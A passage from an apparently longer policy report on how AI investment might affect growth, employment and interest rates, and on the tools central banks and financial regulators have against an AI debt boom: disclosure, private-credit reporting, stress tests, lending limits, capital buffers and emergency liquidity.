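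Young workers are the main exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

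These losses are serious for the people affected but too small to hold back the whole economy. If young workers in exposed jobs earned 2% of all wages and lost 19% of that, total wages would fall by about 0.4%. The figures are better evidence of who might lose first than of a coming shortage of consumer spending. They also come from a period when AI agents could do much less than they can now.

### What separates the scenarios

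Hernández de Cos named three factors that will decide the outcome: how much AI progress relies on consumer demand, how competition affects AI firms' profit margins, and how fast AI products and infrastructure depreciate. All three affect whether a firm expects an innovation to be profitable.

An innovation that earns a profit of π in its first year is worth π/(r + c + d), where r is the interest rate, c is the rate at which competition erodes the profit, and d is the rate at which obsolescence erodes it. A firm will pay for the innovation only if this value exceeds the cost, which the table assumes is 35.

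| | First-year profit | Interest rate | Competition | Obsolescence | Value | Does the firm invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 40 | Yes |
| Displaced workers spend less | 8 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 32 | No |
| The same, with slower competition | 8 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 40 | Yes |
| The same as the second row, with a lower interest rate | 8 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 36 | Yes |

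Consumer demand determines the first-year profit. If AI firms can earn enough by selling to each other and to owners, profit stays at 10 and automation continues towards the second scenario. If they depend on ordinary households, profit falls to 8 and automation may stop. A lower r-star partly offsets this fall by making future profits more valuable, as the last row shows, so a bottleneck isn't inevitable even when workers lose income.

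Competition shortens the time an innovator can earn profits, which discourages investment, but it also lowers prices, so workers can buy more with the same wages. Faster obsolescence also reduces the value of an innovation, but firms that keep replacing old chips put more savings to use. Neither has an obvious overall effect on r-star, so the BIS is right to treat both as unknowns.

All three scenarios would look much alike in their early years, with faster growth and a higher r-star. Workers' share of income is the first useful indicator for distinguishing them. If it holds steady for several years while productivity growth stays high, the bounded boost becomes more likely. If it falls quickly, the next indicator is business investment. Rising investment alongside weak consumer spending would point towards self-improving AI, especially if research kept accelerating and machines took over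 physical work too. A demand bottleneck would be more likely if firms cut investment while AI was still improving and blamed a lack of customers.

An AI bust could also reduce investment by making credit scarce, which would look like a bottleneck for a year or two. Workers' share of income would help distinguish the two, because a bottleneck occurs only after that share has fallen substantially.

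## What central banks and regulators can do

In Mumbai, Hernández de Cos said that AI does not change central banks' mandates. This is legally correct, and the Federal Reserve's policy committee voted unanimously in January 2026 to keep its statement of long-run goals without revision. But an unchanged mandate can still become harder to fulfil, and a debt-financed boom strains the usual division of work between interest rates and financial regulation.

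### What the mandates say

A central bank's mandate is the task the law gives it. Most mandates put price stability first, which many central banks define as inflation of about 2%. The ECB must put stable prices ahead of its other goals, while the Fed must pursue stable prices and maximum employment together.

Financial stability is usually a separate duty from monetary policy. The Fed lists the two separately in its *Financial Stability Report* of May 2026. The Bank of England has one committee that sets interest rates to meet an inflation target, and another that looks for threats to the financial system and can instruct bank regulators. The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks, but investment funds there answer mainly to national market regulators.

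Under this division, interest rates deal with inflation, and rules for banks and funds deal with financial risk. If AI raised productivity so much that inflation fell to 1%, the central bank's mandate would call for lower interest rates, which would make it cheaper to borrow for even more data centres. If AI shares crashed while energy prices kept inflation at 4%, lower rates would help struggling borrowers but make inflation worse. In both cases the central bank would need regulation to deal with the financial risk, but much AI lending comes from non-banks that bank regulators don't supervise.

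### Raising rates in a boom or cutting them afterwards

Economists have argued for decades about whether central banks should "lean" against an asset boom by setting interest rates higher than inflation requires, or "clean" up afterwards by cutting them.

Alan Greenspan thought central banks should deal with the consequences after a bubble bursts rather than try to stop it growing. He argued that they can't reliably recognise a bubble until it bursts, and that a rate rise large enough to stop one would damage the whole economy. The mild recession of 2001 seemed to support his view, but the crisis of 2008 showed how expensive the cleanup can be. Before 2008, BIS economists, notably Claudio Borio and William White, had argued that central banks should respond when credit and asset prices rise quickly together, even if inflation is low.

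The best argument for raising interest rates to restrain a boom is that rates reach every borrower. Jeremy Stein, then a Fed governor, said in 2013 that monetary policy "gets in all of the cracks". If regulators restrict bank lending, borrowers can borrow from a fund instead, but higher interest rates affect the fund too.

The best argument against leaning is that it does more harm than it prevents. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson, a former central banker, compared the two. In a simplified version of his comparison, keeping rates one percentage point higher raises unemployment by 0.5 points for two years, while a crisis raises it by 5 points for two years. Higher rates are then worthwhile only if they reduce the probability of a crisis by at least 10 percentage points, for example from 20% to 10%. Svensson found that the likely reduction was far smaller. But the required reduction depends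 heavily on how long a crisis lasts. If unemployment stayed 5 points higher for six years, a reduction of 3.3 percentage points would be enough.

Sweden's central bank raised its rate from 0.25% to 2% in 2010 and 2011, partly because it was worried about household debt. Inflation fell to around zero, and by 2015 the bank had cut its rate below zero. Raising rates late in a boom can be especially dangerous. In a 2021 study of the history of advanced economies, Moritz Schularick, Lucas ter Steege and Felix Ward found that raising rates during a credit and asset price boom was more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one.

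### Interest rates and the AI boom

Raising interest rates does little to slow AI investment. In the earlier example, a company that spent 500 on AI equipment needed a yearly profit of 150 to cover depreciation and a 10% return. If the required return rises to 11%, it needs 155, about 3% more. But a family that borrows $300,000 for 30 years pays 11% more each month if the mortgage rate rises from 6% to 7%. Raising rates to restrain the AI boom would therefore hurt house building long before it stopped a hyperscaler that is afraid of losing the market.

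Higher rates would have more effect on share prices, and on neoclouds and developers with floating-rate loans. But these neoclouds and developers are also among the borrowers most likely to default, so raising rates at this stage could cause the bust it was meant to prevent.

In late 2026 the Fed didn't have to settle this dispute, because inflation already gave it a reason to raise rates. It raised them in September. In October it voted ten to two to keep its rate at 3.75–4%, and both dissenters wanted an increase, according to 东方财富网's *美联储10月会议纪要* (2026). Almost all officials thought further increases would probably be appropriate.

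AI influenced this decision through inflation. Many officials said that AI construction was straining supply and raising the price of consumer technology, and several thought the pressure was spreading to other industries, 中财网 reported. Officials who wanted to wait were interested in whether demand for AI investment would last. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) described similar worries among a large group of officials at the June meeting, Kevin Warsh's first as chair. Such decisions will be harder if inflation returns to 2% while AI debt keeps growing.

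### Disclosure of leases and guarantees

Accounting standard setters decide which commitments a company must report, and securities regulators enforce those rules. Better disclosure is probably the easiest of the available tools to use.

The Fed looked closely at data-centre financing for the first time in its November stability report. According to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026), the Fed found that seven companies, the five hyperscalers and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, had signed over $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They also had over $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech on 16 November that these obligations have grown faster than the companies' recorded debt (EconoTimes,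 *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

The total is the most the companies could have to pay, and the Fed warned against comparing it directly with debt. Investors also need to know what would make the payments fall due. Suppose a company has given ten guarantees of 15 each, each with a 10% chance of having to be paid. The expected cost is 15. If the guarantees are independent, the chance of paying on five or more is below 0.2%. If all ten depend on demand for AI and would fall due together, there is a 10% chance of paying the full 150. The accounts would show the same total of 150 in both cases.

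New disclosure rules for listed companies would still not cover developers and financing vehicles that don't publish accounts. Disclosure would not reduce anyone's debts, but it could stop a panic from spreading to sound companies. Barr warned that opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". The hyperscalers have little reason to volunteer more information, because complex financing helps them keep their high credit ratings and share prices, as Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) points out in *Data Centers*.

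### Reporting by private credit funds

Private credit funds publish little, but regulators can require confidential reports. Large fund managers in the United States report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and those in the European Union report to national regulators. EU rules that took effect in April 2026 also limit borrowing by funds that make loans.

These reports mostly contain totals, such as a fund's size and debts. A list of individual loans and their collateral would be more useful, because it could show that two funds had lent against the same chips or that ten funds depended on one tenant. Inflated valuations would be harder to spot, since managers usually value their own loans, and a national regulator would still see only part of an international chain of lenders.

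Somebody also has to analyse the data. The US government created the Office of Financial Research after the 2008 crisis to collect and study such data. The office reduced its workforce in 2025 "to align with the Administration's goals", according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The FSB has a task force on non-bank data, but it can only make recommendations to its members.

### Stress tests with an AI crash

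A stress test estimates whether banks would have enough capital after a hypothetical crisis. Supervisors run these tests on large banks and can make weak ones hold more capital.

Testing banks against a fall in share prices alone would add little to existing stress tests. In its 2025 test, the Fed assumed that unemployment would reach 10% and that share prices would fall by 50%, far more than the 20% in Bloomberg's AI scenario. It also ran a separate exercise that year on banks' exposure to non-banks.

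An AI scenario would be more useful if it traced how the losses are connected. Suppose a bank has promised to lend a private credit fund up to 100, and the fund has borrowed 40. In a crash, the fund borrows the other 60 to pay investors who want their money back. The bank's exposure rises from 40 to 100 just as the data centre loans that secure the fund's borrowing lose value.

Warsh said in November that Fed staff had started to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. This should help officials prepare, but modelling alone doesn't require any bank to hold more capital.

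Tests of individual banks also miss the effects of many firms selling at once. In December 2025 the Bank of England began an exercise to capture these effects, asking banks and private market investors how they would respond to a severe global shock. In June 2026 its deputy governor Sarah Breeden called for more advanced stress tests and suggested considering circuit breakers that would interrupt trading, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *BoE*. She was concerned about AI agents that all trade in the same way, which is a different problem from data centre debt.

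### Limits on banks' lending to non-banks

Under the Basel Committee's standards, which national regulators enforce, a bank can't lend more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or a group of connected borrowers. A bank with core capital of 100 can't lend 30 to one private credit fund, but it can lend 10 to each of eight funds. If each fund has put a quarter of its money into data centres for the same tenant, the bank has an indirect exposure of 20 to that tenant and may not know it.

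Several Fed officials said in October that supervisors' data "may not fully capture banks' indirect exposure through nonbank financial institutions", according to minutes quoted in International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). The Fed estimated that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies and vehicles involved in the boom. That figure includes loans to big technology firms and utilities, so much of it would be safe in an AI bust. US banks' commitments to other financial firms of all kinds had passed $2.8 trillion by the second quarter.

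Stricter limits may only move the risk. In 2013 US regulators told banks to be more careful about lending to heavily indebted companies. New York Fed economists Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that non-banks took over some of this lending, and borrowed more from banks while doing so.

The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes that US policymakers keep pension funds out of speculative securities linked to data centres, possibly by making them sell what they already own. This would protect pension savings from later losses, but forced sales would lower prices immediately. The buyers might also be funds that invest borrowed money, which are less able than pension funds to wait for prices to recover.

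### Capital buffers for banks

Regulators can make banks build up extra capital in good times and let them use it in a crisis. Suppose a bank has loans of 1,000 and capital of 120, and must hold capital equal to 12% of its loans, including a buffer of two percentage points. It loses 15 on its loans in an AI bust, which leaves loans of 985 and capital of 105. At 12%, that capital supports loans of only 875, so the bank must cut its loans by 110 or raise new capital. If the regulator releases the buffer, the requirement drops to 10%, the same capital supports loans of 1,050, and the bank doesn't need to cut lending.

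The Bank of England sets the countercyclical buffer for Britain and aims for 2% in normal times. In the euro area, national authorities set it and the ECB can raise it. The Fed has the same power but had never used it by the end of 2025.

The international guide for setting the buffer, which is based on BIS research, compares total private credit as a percentage of GDP with its long-run trend. It suggests a buffer once credit is more than two percentage points above the trend. It would probably have missed the AI boom in the United States, where AI debt has soared but total business and household debt has been falling relative to GDP, according to Yicai's summary of the Fed's November report. Regulators would have to depart from the guide to use the buffer against AI debt.

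Buffers would also help only banks, whose capital in the United States is already near a record high. They would not help hedge funds, whose leverage was at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013.

### Emergency liquidity

In a panic, a central bank can lend to sound firms, normally banks, that have run short of cash. The Fed can lend more widely in a crisis if the Treasury secretary agrees. Since January 2025, the Bank of England has had a facility to lend to insurers and pension funds against British government bonds when the market for those bonds is in serious trouble.

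Sometimes a central bank's promise to buy bonds is almost enough on its own. After the Fed announced in March 2020 that it would buy corporate bonds, companies could borrow again before it had bought any, and it eventually bought only about $14 billion.

Most of those companies had viable businesses that the pandemic had interrupted. A data centre that has lost its tenant needs customers, and a loan would only postpone its default. If a central bank lent against its chips and they lost their value, the public could bear the loss. Lenders who expect a rescue also have less reason to be careful now.

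Emergency lending may have to become faster too. According to the Hong Kong site Now Finance, Barr warned that AI agents moving customers' deposits automatically could shorten a bank run to minutes. Supervisors who are used to arranging support over a weekend would then be too late.

### Where the authorities differ

Fed officials became much more worried about AI during 2026. In January only "some participants" discussed vulnerabilities in the sector, according to the minutes that TrendMacro (2026) reproduced. By October almost all participants discussed what would happen if AI returns disappointed investors, and most said AI debt was growing quickly, much of it through complex and opaque structures.

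In the Fed's autumn survey, 87% of the market professionals who responded named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The survey had only 23 respondents, and some were thinking of cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

The main authorities agree with the BIS about opaque financing but emphasise different dangers.

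| Authority | Main contribution in 2026 | Main difference from the BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Estimated off-balance-sheet obligations and banks' exposure | More confident that banks and households can absorb a shock |
| ECB | Examined AI debt and called for a system-wide approach to regulating non-banks | More specific about regulation |
| Bank of England | Warned about circular financing and began testing private markets | Can change bank requirements itself |
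| FSB | Warned about growing leverage in bond and share markets | Concentrates on leveraged investors, not over-investment |
| IMF | Modelled an AI crash | Adrian saw no classic bubble in June |

The Fed and the BIS disagree most about how severe a crisis could be. In its November report, the Fed called the banking sector "sound and resilient overall". According to 东方财富网, the Fed's October minutes said that the financial system might amplify shocks somewhat more than usual, but that the finances of banks and households provided important protection. The BIS compared a severe credit shock with 2008 and March 2020. These views are compatible, since the BIS was describing an extreme case, but they imply different levels of urgency.

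The BIS also emphasizes the arms race between AI firms more than other institutions do. Central banks and financial regulators have no good tool against it. Competition authorities could examine the deals between suppliers and labs, but an agreement among rivals to invest less might break competition law. Adrian said in Sintra that the policymakers' task "is not to slow innovation". The ECB complained more narrowly in November that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand for AI there is.

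In Mumbai, Hernández de Cos called for better measurement, judgment, "policy agility" and international cooperation, but he recommended no specific tool. The head of the BIS has good reasons not to prescribe one response. Korea may need to restrain house prices while the United States needs better data on private credit, and the appropriate interest rate would differ across his three long-run scenarios. But national authorities can easily agree with a general call for caution without changing their policies.

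### The BIS's record of warnings

Critics complain that the BIS warns constantly and never says when the trouble will come. Its record is mixed. White and Borio warned about excessive credit for years before the 2008 crisis, which proved them right about the danger. In the early 2010s the BIS again called for higher interest rates, at first mainly because of inflation and later because of financial risks. Paul Krugman and other economists criticised it for finding new reasons for the same advice. Inflation in the United States and the euro area then stayed mostly below 2% for the rest of the decade, so following that advice would probably have reduced employment for little benefit.

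A warning can justify precautions even if it doesn't say when a crisis will happen. Suppose a crisis would cost 100 and has a 10% chance of happening in any year. A measure that reduces the damage by a fifth saves an average of 2 a year. It is worth having if it costs 1 a year, even though it will look unnecessary in nine years out of ten, but not if it costs 5. A warning without a date is therefore a good reason to improve disclosure and loan reporting, which are cheap, but not to raise interest rates, which is expensive. The advice of the early 2010s went wrong mainly because it recommended raising rates.

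This defence doesn't excuse warnings that no evidence could contradict. The BIS could give a rough probability of a bust, or say which changes in cash flow, debt or AI revenue would lead it to withdraw its warning. Either would let outsiders check its judgement without the BIS having to name a date.
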